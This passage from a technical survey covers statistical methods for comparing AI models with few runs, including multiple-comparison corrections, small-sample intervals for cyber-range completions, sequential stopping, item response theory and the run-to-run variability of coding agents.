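With five models there are ten pairs to compare. If all five were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 0.05 threshold would find at least one significant difference more than a quarter of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.005 for ten pairs. The z-value required for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.81, and Miller's example needs about 1,640 questions instead of 969. For the team's four models and six pairs, the correction raises the minimum detectable difference under Miller's assumptions from 8.4 to 10.4 points.

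The team needs fewer questions if it compares four new models only with its existing model. That makes four comparisons, and the example needs about 1,380 questions. Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni and gives the same protection against false positives. It ranks the p-values and tests the smallest at 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next at 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Checking the scores every evening and stopping at the first significant gap also produces false winners, unless the team uses intervals designed for repeated looks.

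Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to an older table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including one of 1.3 points, so even thousands of questions did not guarantee a reliable order for models about a point apart. A paired analysis might have separated more of the models, but Chandrahas could not do one because only the overall scores were public.

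### When there are only ten attempts

The methods so far assume that errors in a score follow a bell curve. This normal approximation works well with thousands of questions but poorly with a handful of long tasks.

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps and would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer checkpoint had completed it in 6 of 10. AISI cited the newer checkpoint's results as evidence that later versions of the same model can be notably more capable.

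The Wilson interval is more reliable than the normal approximation for such small numbers. If *p̂* is the observed success rate in *n* attempts and *z* is 1.96, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

This moves the centre of the interval towards 50% and keeps the limits between 0 and 100%. The table compares it with the normal approximation and a Bayesian interval.

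| Completions in ten attempts | Normal approximation | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0–0% | 0–28% | 0–28% |
| 3 | 2–58% | 11–60% | 11–61% |
| 6 | 30–90% | 31–83% | 31–83% |

The intervals for 3 and 6 completions overlap widely. To compare the checkpoints directly, the evaluator can use Fisher's exact test, which works with small counts. It holds the total fixed at nine completions in 20 attempts and calculates the probability that randomly dividing the attempts into two groups of ten would split the completions at least as unevenly as 6 to 3. That probability is about 37%, so the completion counts alone are weak evidence of a jump.

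AISI also found that the newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. These completions show that the newer checkpoint can carry out the simulated attack, but not that the earlier one never could. Even if the earlier checkpoint had failed all ten attempts, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.21. If the true completion rates on "The Last Ones" were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take up to four billion tokens per checkpoint.

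Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such methods on simulated evaluations with known true success rates. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the basis of the normal approximation.) Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. When a model gets everything right or everything wrong, this normal-approximation interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The bootstrap, which resamples the results, also performed badly. Fisher's test and the Clopper–Pearson interval, another exact method, are conservative, and their intervals are often wider than necessary.

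Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for a single model. The Bayesian method starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then updates from the results. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the plausible rates follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, which standard software can calculate instantly. Applied to the two checkpoints, the same method gives about a 90% probability that the newer one has the higher completion rate. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 13 points lower to 60 points higher for the newer checkpoint, so the size of any improvement is very uncertain.

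Critics of Bayesian methods object that the starting assumption affects the result, and with ten attempts it can. An evaluator with good reason to expect a low rate might choose a different starting assumption. In further simulations with a mismatched starting assumption, Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation and often did better. Bowyer and colleagues also provide Bayesian intervals for paired and clustered questions, for which they found no simple alternative that worked well on small samples.

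Repeated success on a few tasks has the same weakness. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's main cyber suite on every attempt. If those six were a random sample of similar tasks, the Wilson interval for the share it can solve would run from 61% to 100%, and more attempts at the same six would not narrow it.

### What a clean record rules out

Safety testers often want to show that something does not happen. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of doing something harmful in any one run. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean record leaves plausible:

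(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Excluding a rate of 1 in 200 takes 598 clean runs, and excluding 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. If each run lasts half an hour and 50 run at once, the first takes about 6 hours and the second about 30. Excluding 1 in 10,000 would take nearly 30,000 runs and more than 12 days, which is longer than many evaluation windows.

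If the 300 runs consist of ten prompts repeated 30 times each, and the prompt alone determines whether the model misbehaves, the team has only ten independent observations, and the upper limit rises to about 26%. Missed cases also raise the limit. If the reviewer or model judge catches only 80% of harmful acts, the limit after 300 independent, apparently clean runs is 1.25% instead of 1%.

Failing to find a difference between two models does not show that they are equal. In the paired example, the interval from −1.8 to 11.8 points includes zero, but it also includes a 10-point lead for Model A. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that anyone reporting "no change" should state how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan also compares two sets of answers from the same model to see how much of an apparent change is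 noise. One part of the test has 30 questions in six wordings each, which Kaplan treats as 30 independent units rather than 180.

### Errors that more questions do not reduce

A standard error reflects only the sources of variation that the evaluator includes in the calculation. Most calculations include the questions and answers but leave out the choice of prompt, judge and scaffold. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated that the usual standard errors in a safety test and a test of political classification were 53% to 70% smaller than those corrected for this omission. An interval reported as ±3 points should therefore have been about ±6 to ±10.

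In the safety test, three model judges graded 141 responses. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. An evaluator who uses only one judge cannot detect either effect.

More data can make such intervals misleading. Messing calculated intervals from a single judge and prompt, using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of answers. Their coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of that one judge's opinion. In the safety test, using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using every combination of five prompts and three judges, with eight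 repeats each, would cut the standard error by only another 5% and cost 120 times as much as the original design.

Pairing removes some of this error. A judge who is equally strict with both models doesn't change the gap between their scores, but one who favours a model's style does. Scaffolds can also distort the gap. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the published intervals accounted only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separated 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs in the ranking. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16. Variation in how particular models and scaffolds worked together was about 3.5 points. With a single scaffold, the standard error of the gap between two models would therefore be at least about 5 points, however many tasks they attempted.

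These corrections suit claims about judges and scaffolds in general, but are too cautious for a claim about one fixed set-up. They also matter less when software can check the answers. On MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%. The coding team can check most repairs with software, but it uses a single scaffold. Unless it tests several, it should limit its claim to how the models compare when run with that scaffold.

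## Methods that reach an answer with fewer runs

The team's plan requires 4,000 runs, even if one model is far ahead by the first evening. The team could avoid some of these runs by stopping when the evidence is strong enough, using only the most informative questions, or predicting some results from earlier models or cheap graders.

### Why an ordinary interval cannot decide when to stop

If two models are equally good, a 95% interval for the gap between them has a 5% chance of wrongly excluding zero at a single check, and each further check adds another chance of this error. A team that checks after each of four equal batches and stops the first time the interval excludes zero will declare a false winner about 13% of the time. With ten checks the figure is about 19%, and with unlimited data and checks the team is certain to declare a false winner eventually.

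A confidence sequence removes this problem. It is a series of intervals *C₁, C₂, …* with the guarantee

P(θ lies in *Cₙ* for every *n*) ≥ 1 − δ,

where *θ* is the true value and *δ* the accepted risk of error. An ordinary interval has this guarantee for only one *n*, fixed in advance. Because the intervals in a confidence sequence are anytime-valid, the team can look after every result and stop when it likes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple recipe for scores between 0 and 1, which allots a share *δₙ* of the risk to each look and sets the margin *bₙ* around the average:

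δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)).

The margin is about 19 points after 200 results, compared with 7 for an ordinary interval at a score of 50%. This recipe divides the risk crudely, and sharper methods give narrower intervals.

Many of the more efficient methods use an e-process, which works like the balance of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected balance is at most 1 whenever the gambler stops, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore reject the hypothesis as soon as the balance reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting it if it is true.

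### A clear gap and a near tie

A comparison of two models that attempt each task once can, like McNemar's test, use only the tasks on which they disagree. After *d* disagreements, of which Model A has won *a*, one suitable e-process is

E = 2ᵈ / ((d + 1) × C(d, a)),

where C(d, a) is the number of ways to choose *a* items from *d*. *E* starts at 1 and grows if the split becomes too uneven in either direction. The table follows two invented comparisons in which the models disagree on 30% of tasks. Model A leads by 18 points in the first and by 2 in the second.

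| Tasks completed | Clear gap: A wins–B wins | E | Near tie: A wins–B wins | E |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 12–3 | 4.5 | 8–7 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 24–6 | 58 | 16–14 | 0.24 |
| 150 | 36–9 | 863 | 24–21 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 48–12 | 13,500 | 32–28 | 0.18 |

With the clear gap, the team can stop after 100 tasks and save half the work. An ordinary exact test would give a p-value of about 0.035 after 50 tasks, but the team could not rely on that p-value if it planned to keep checking. With the Bonferroni correction for the team's six pairs of models, *E* has to reach 120, which it does in the third batch.

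In the near tie, *E* never gets close to the threshold of 20. If the same proportions continued, it would reach 20 after roughly 10,000 tasks. A test of fixed size would need about 5,900 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, so a test that allows early stopping can need more tasks when two models are close.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and arrive in random order. Following the advice to start the longest tasks first would break the random order, and so would counting results as they arrive, because quick runs finish before slow ones. The team therefore has to draw the batches at random and wait for each batch to finish before checking, although it can still start the longest tasks first within a batch. If it repeats tasks, it should combine each task's runs into one result before updating *E*.

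Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the winner's lead, because a comparison is more likely to stop when the leading model has been lucky. The team should report the lead with an anytime-valid interval.

### How CELEUS works

*CELEUS* (2026) describes a method for estimating one model's error rate on a large pool of questions with as few true grades as possible. The evaluator first collects the model's answers to the whole pool and uses a smaller model to predict a score for each answer. CELEUS then repeats five steps:

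1. It gives every ungraded answer a chance of selection, with a higher chance where the predicted score seems likely to be wrong. No chance may fall below a set minimum.
2. It draws one answer at random using those chances, and obtains the true grade.
3. It estimates the error rate for the pool from the earlier true grades and, for the other answers, the predicted scores. It then adds a correction, the prediction's error on the answer just drawn, divided by the number of questions and by that answer's chance of selection.
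4. It updates an e-process for each possible error rate and removes the rates that the evidence has ruled out. The remaining rates form the interval.
5. It widens the interval because the pool is itself only a sample of possible questions, and stops if the result is no more than 5 points wide.

Dividing by the chance of selection makes the estimate right on average even if the predictions are poor. Poor predictions make the interval shrink more slowly, but its guarantee still holds.

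The experiments tested older open models, such as Llama-3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, on film-review sentiment, news topics and the MMLU questions. Models with seven or eight billion parameters made the predictions. CELEUS typically needed between 3,156 and 5,840 true grades, 54–62% fewer than a standard e-process with random selection. In a separate simulation, CELEUS missed the true value 2.1% of the time. An earlier method called Cer-Eval missed it 16.1% of the time, despite a nominal limit of 5%, because it used the same data to group the questions and to calculate the interval.

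These savings would not help the coding team much. The tested model has to answer every question before CELEUS starts, so the method reduces grading but not runs. That helps when experts do the grading, but the team's software can easily check a repair. The widening in step 5 would also add about 10.5 points on either side for a pool of 200 tasks, compared with about 0.6 points for the film-review pool of 68,221 questions, so the interval could never become as narrow as 5 points. The team could leave out the widening if it made a claim about those 200 tasks only. As with the other methods for early stopping, the guarantee holds only if the model stays the same, so an unnoticed change to the provider's service would break it.

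### Planned checks and Bayesian stopping

Clinical trials often use group-sequential tests, which allow a limited number of checks at times fixed in advance. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Stuart Pocock's version to AI evaluation. Pocock's test uses the same stricter threshold for significance at every check, which keeps the total risk of a false finding at 5%. With four checks, the gap has to be at least 2.36 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. In the example with the clear gap, it is 2.32 standard errors from zero after 50 tasks and 3.29 after 100, so the Pocock test would stop after 100 tasks, as the e-process does.

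Arviv and colleagues tested early stopping by replaying the stored answers of 206 vision-language models, which process images as well as text, on 31 benchmarks. Stopping once the margin of error reached ±2.5 points avoided 80% of the evaluation. Stopping when more questions added little precision avoided 44% and widened the margin by only 0.132 points. The larger saving comes from accepting a rougher score, and a margin of ±2.5 points will often be too wide to separate two leading models. The method also assumes independent results, a roughly normal test statistic and a number of checks fixed in advance. A team that adds an unplanned check loses the statistical guarantee, whereas an e-process would allow the extra check. The experiments did not correct for comparing many pairs of models, so a team ranking several models would have to add a correction.

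*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a Bayesian stopping tool from the UK AI Security Institute that works with Inspect. It tracks the width of a Bayesian interval for each question and for each combination of model and task, and stops sampling where the interval is narrow enough. If reaching the target width would take too many runs, it can also stop when the interval is barely narrowing.

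Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings of about 200 questions with ten runs each. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the scores ranged from low to high on right-or-wrong, graded and continuous scales. Pilditch completed every planned run and had the software record when it would have stopped, so that the early and full results could be compared directly. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. It would have changed the score by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most.

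Part of this saving comes from the large number of runs originally planned. A team that had planned two runs per question would have had far fewer to cut, and Pilditch notes that the size of the saving depends on the design. The nine settings also provide little evidence about rare abilities. A model that fails its first few dozen runs has a low estimated success rate and a narrow interval, so a simple rule might stop the evaluation before the first success. When the estimate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine settings had an estimate low enough to trigger this safeguard, which Pilditch examined separately.

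Statisticians disagree about whether Bayesian results need correction for early stopping. Many Bayesians accept the stopping rule principle, which holds that the same data support the same conclusion whether the evaluator stopped according to plan or because the result looked good. Critics reply that users also need to know how often the procedure misleads. If the Bayesian calculation starts by treating all gaps as equally plausible, its interval is nearly the same as the ordinary one, and four checks on two equal models will again produce a false winner about 13% of the time. If true gaps occur as often as the starting assumption implies, the Bayesian interval keeps its stated accuracy on average under any stopping rule, but this is not guaranteed for a particular gap, such as zero. Stopping once the interval is narrow enough reduces the danger, because the evaluator does not wait for a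 winner to appear. For a result that may block a release, the team should simulate its stopping rule on equal models and report how often it finds a difference.

### Choosing the most informative questions

A question that every model gets right does not help to rank them. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, describes how useful each question is. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly:

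P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))).

*θᵢ* is the model's ability, *bⱼ* is the question's difficulty, and *aⱼ* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a discrimination of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a model one unit below it 12%. The information from one answer is proportional to *aⱼ²P(1 − P)*, so a question that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly gives about 13 times as much information as an equally discriminating one it has a 98% chance of answering correctly.

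In adaptive testing, the evaluator starts with a medium-difficulty question, updates the estimate of the model's ability after each answer, and picks the unused question that is most informative at that level. A fixed short test uses the same carefully chosen questions for every model, so it is easier to run in parallel.

Fixed subsets drew wide attention in 2024 with tinyBenchmarks, in which Polo and colleagues used item response theory to choose about 100 questions per benchmark and predicted full scores with a typical error of about 2 points. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested both fixed subsets and adaptive testing on safety benchmarks. It used the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 questions, and reports that 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict performance on the whole suite. Costa says that CAISI, the AI centre within NIST, has also used item-response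 modelling, combined with fixed scaffolds and token budgets.

Even when the error in each score is small, a subset can rank two models in the wrong order. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) proposes measuring how far apart two models must score on the full benchmark for the subset to consistently rank them correctly. If two models disagree on 30% of questions and one leads by 5 points, a simple calculation gives a random subset of 100 questions about an 82% chance of ranking them correctly. With a 1-point lead, the chance is about 57%. Well-chosen questions can improve on this, but only if the estimates of their difficulty and discrimination also hold for the new models.

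Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well those estimates work on data resembling AI benchmark results in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. Tests for people usually have many test-takers and relatively few questions, while AI benchmarks often have few models and thousands of questions. Models' abilities may also fall into clusters, whereas standard methods often assume a bell curve. They simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks and compared four estimation tools. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve.

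*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found similar problems in synthetic data. The standard program mirt gave no estimates with 2,000 or 5,000 questions, and another, py-irt, was slower and less accurate than the alternatives. Adding models improved the estimates for the questions, but evaluators with only days to work cannot wait for more models to appear.

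Sample size is less of a problem for large public benchmarks. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 1,000 models' answers to the full MMLU test, and difficulty estimates from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.99. However, the models represented only 50 combinations of family and size, and both halves came from the same collection, so their agreement does not show that the estimates would hold for a model trained in a new way. A new benchmark or safety-critical task may have no past answers at all, which Pilditch gives as a reason to prefer methods that need no previously measured questions.

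The formula also assumes that answers to different questions are related only through ability. *Enough is enough*, an essay on measuring diminishing returns in benchmarks, points out that real answers violate this assumption, so adding questions brings less information than the formula suggests. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) explains that, under item response theory, two models with the same number of correct answers can receive different ability estimates if they miss different questions. The team therefore has to say in its plan whether the ability estimate or the ordinary score will decide the ranking.

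### Correcting predictions with true scores

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap, fallible scores with a smaller number of true ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges:

corrected score = judge's average − average of (judge's score − true score) on the checked sample.

Suppose a model judge passes 66% of 2,000 answers. Human experts and the judge both grade a separate random sample of 200 answers, and the judge's pass rate is 6 points higher than the experts'. The corrected score is therefore 60%. If the judge disagrees with the experts on 10% of answers, the standard error is about 2.4 points, compared with 3.5 from the 200 expert grades alone. Without the judge, the team would need about 400 expert grades to get the same precision.

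A worse judge can cancel the benefit. If the judge disagrees with the experts on 30% of answers but still overstates the pass rate by 6 points, the standard error is 4.0, and the team would have done better to ignore the judge. Weighted versions of the method can limit the loss by giving a poor judge less influence. All versions need the experts to check a random sample of answers, because checking only those that look suspicious would bias the correction.

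Earlier models' records can also supply the predictions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested BenchPress, a tool that predicts a new model's missing benchmark scores from a few known ones. For each of 27 models released up to the time of GPT-5.1, the training data came only from earlier models. The median error was 9.20 points when BenchPress had one of the new model's scores, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Part of the improvement may be automatic, because the pooled results counted scores already given to BenchPress as zero error. Even an error of 2.57 points is too large to rank models a point or two apart, but the predictions may help a team decide which benchmarks to run first.

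*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) extends the idea to stored answers from models that attempted different questions. This could suit public records, which are often incomplete. The evidence comes from two suites, one with 18 tasks and 93 models and the other with 16 tasks and 45 models.

### When a new model is unlike the old ones

Adaptive tests, fixed subsets and predictions from past scores all depend on the new model resembling earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Simply taking a random sample of questions and fitting a regression to predict the rest beat most of the more elaborate methods. But all the methods got markedly worse when the new model was stronger than those used to train them, as in frontier evaluations, and few then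 beat the plain average of a random sample. The researchers also developed a method that corrects its predictions. It consistently beat the random-sample average, even on stronger models, but the gains were modest and still depended on how similar the new model was to earlier ones.

In an invented example, a benchmark is half mathematics and half coding, and every earlier model scored about the same on each half, so a short test uses only the mathematics questions. A new model, trained heavily on mathematics, solves 90% of those but only 60% of the coding questions. The short test predicts a total score of 90%, but the true score is 75%. Adding more mathematics questions would make the wrong prediction look more certain.

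If the team instead checks 100 random questions from the whole benchmark, it can correct the prediction to about 75%. This prevents the bias, but because the prediction was the same for every question, it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. The corrected score has a standard error of 4.3 points, the same as the 100 random questions would have given without the prediction.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines predictions from old models with a confidence sequence, so the team can stop early without assuming the predictions are accurate. If they are poor, the interval narrows more slowly but remains valid. Concentrating on a few questions expected to be informative can also slow the narrowing, and in some of the experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than the adaptive rules.

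A team can check whether a model has an unusual profile before relying on a shortened test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses person-fit statistics, which measure how far a model's pattern of right and wrong answers departs from the pattern expected at its estimated ability. A model that fails many easy questions and solves many hard ones would stand out. The check can only use questions the model has answered, so a test containing only mathematics questions would not reveal a weakness in coding. The team should set aside part of its budget for a random sample of questions from every category, and run the full test if the model's results on that sample differ from those predicted from the shortened test.

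## Repeated-run experiments and how far scores move when nothing is changed

Every plan for a short comparison depends on how much a model's score varies between runs. The most direct way to measure this is to run the same test many times without changing anything. Bjarnason and colleagues did this with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and their results were the reason for giving the coding team five runs per task. In each task, an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and automated tests check the repair.

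The experiment combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures (zero and the setting each model's developer recommends). Ten runs of each of the 12 combinations produced 60,000 transcripts. All three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, and none was at the frontier in late 2026. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, followed by the standard deviation of the ten scores.

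| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

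The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Two runs picked at random would usually be closer, differing by about 1.7 points on average at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points. That is still enough to reverse the order of two models a point apart. A power analysis shows that, at this spread, an evaluator needs about 9 complete runs per agent to detect a 2-point gap and 36 to detect a 1-point gap. At the largest spread in the table, these numbers rise to 13 and 51.

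At a temperature of zero, the standard deviation did not fall in any of the six cases and rose in four, although in theory this setting makes every run identical. Ten runs give too rough an estimate of the standard deviation to show that zero temperature increases the spread, but they clearly show that some spread remains. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other, so an evaluator who chooses it for repeatability may end up measuring a much weaker agent.

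Repeated runs also cannot show whether the set-up suits the model. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, which allowed 100 tool calls per run instead of 500. Ten runs with either scaffold alone would have produced consistent scores without revealing the 29-point difference.

### How one word changes the outcome

One task was to add a method to Paginator, the part of the web framework Django that divides long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, the first continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the second with a plan to "check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent then searched inside a single file. This search led to the right file, but the agent inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. In the second run,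 the agent searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the task.

An agent's next step depends on everything already in its transcript, including its own words and the output of its tools, so a small difference between runs can grow. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent typically diverged at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero, in transcripts that often run to thousands of tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the effect but have not yet tested this.

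### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a calculation can affect the answer. A forum post that summarises the research, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer cannot store the 0.1 as part of such a large number. Calculating 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

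In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued, in passages that Willison (2025) quotes, that the order varies mainly because the load on the server changes, which alters the number of requests it processes together. Many people had assumed that the order varied because processors work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times.

A provider's server groups requests from many users into batches. *Vosti* (2026) explains that the programs running on the graphics processors divide and order their sums according to the shape of the data, which depends on the batch. A different batch can therefore change the last digits of the model's scores for possible next tokens. At temperature zero the model picks the token with the highest score, so a tiny change matters only when two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score. A transcript of thousands of tokens is likely to contain at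 least one near tie.

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by doing the sums in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this produced 1,000 identical outputs from the small model Qwen3-8B but lowered throughput, the amount of text a server produces in a given time, by about 61.5%. The developers of the serving software SGLang later got the reduction down to about 34%. In tests for *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when just one of 11 requests in a batch needed a repeatable answer, because all 11 had to use the slower calculations.

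Newer methods are faster. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of the calculations instead of rewriting them, and reports throughput 15% to 324% higher than with the original solution. Evaluators can use these methods only on a server they control, so anyone testing a commercial model through its provider's endpoint has to accept whatever the provider runs. *Vosti* adds that fixing the arithmetic is not enough if the server splits up long prompts or reuses stored results differently from one request to the next.

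A perfectly repeatable server would not make one run more representative, because the agent would either fail the Django task every time or succeed every time.

### Success in any attempt or in every attempt

Repeated runs also show how often an agent succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time. If an agent has solved a task in *c* of *m* runs, the two measures for *k* attempts are

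pass@k = average of [1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)],

pass^k = average of [C(c, k) / C(m, k)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the average covers all the tasks. For a task that an agent solves in 4 of 10 runs, a random pair of runs contains at least one success 67% of the time and two successes 13% of the time.

DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt at its recommended temperature. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on about 37% of the tasks. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent. It solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time, but its results were still mixed on 27%.

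The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works, while pass^k suits an automated service that has to succeed every time. Comparing one model's pass@5 with another's pass@1 is misleading, because extra attempts alone raised scores by up to 24.9 points (for Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature zero).

### What stays hidden when the tasks are fixed

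Bjarnason and colleagues used the same 500 tasks in every run, so their standard deviations do not show how the scores would change on other tasks. For a score of 64% on 500 independent tasks, the full standard error is about 2.1 points. Judging by Devstral-2's results with nano-agent, re-run noise alone has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Because variances add, removing that noise would still leave a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of tasks. A report of "64%, plus or minus 1.1" would therefore describe only the agent's consistency on these 500 tasks.

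### Unstable tasks and steadier totals

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) show how a total can stay fairly steady while individual results change. Their benchmark has 16 coding scenarios, each with a relaxed and an irritable simulated user, for 32 test points. They ran GLM-5.1 five times, choosing it because a middling model would expose the variation. It passed the automated checks on 15 points in every run, failed them on one point in every run, and passed them on the other 16 in some runs but not others.

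Despite this, the overall score, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94. An unlucky failure on one point often offset a lucky pass on another, and the automated checks make up only a sixth of the score. If the other models vary as much as GLM-5.1, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Single runs therefore can't show whether DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 64.8, is better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 64.1. Opus 4.7 scored 81.5 with the same scaffold, and its lead over both is too large for this variation to explain.

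Tests of newer models show much the same pattern. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs faster, reports three rounds with eight agents. The standard deviation of an agent's score was between 0.6 and 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last each time, while the others swapped places with close neighbours. The winner's lead, however, varied from 6.7 to 3.5 to 8.1 points over the three rounds.

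In *EvoWeb* (2026), closed frontier models developed 32 web applications, each through a series of ten requests. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the main grade was 0.004 for Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The gap of 0.001 between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is therefore meaningless, while the gaps of 0.05 or more between tiers of models are at least twice the standard deviation of the least stable models. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but a sixfold difference suggests that evaluators should not assume that the noise measured for one model applies to all the others.

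Scores on long simulations can vary more between runs. In *Business Arena* (2026), agents trade in a simulated marketplace and their score is their final net worth. Differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35.2% of the variation in scores. The benchmark's analysis also estimates reliability, the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from lasting differences between models. The estimate was 0.89 for the average of five runs and 0.94 for the average of ten, which implies about 0.63 for a single run. All the runs used the same simulated market, so these figures do not show whether the models would rank the same way in another one.

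### Fifty-two runs of a single task

A company choosing an agent for one job cannot count on luck evening out over hundreds of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) examines this situation with a single task, in which agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score, measured on a hidden set of a million flights, is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a punctual one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The starting program scored 0.7148.

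One experiment paired three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same pairing. When two agents were compared on the same model, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of three runs each.

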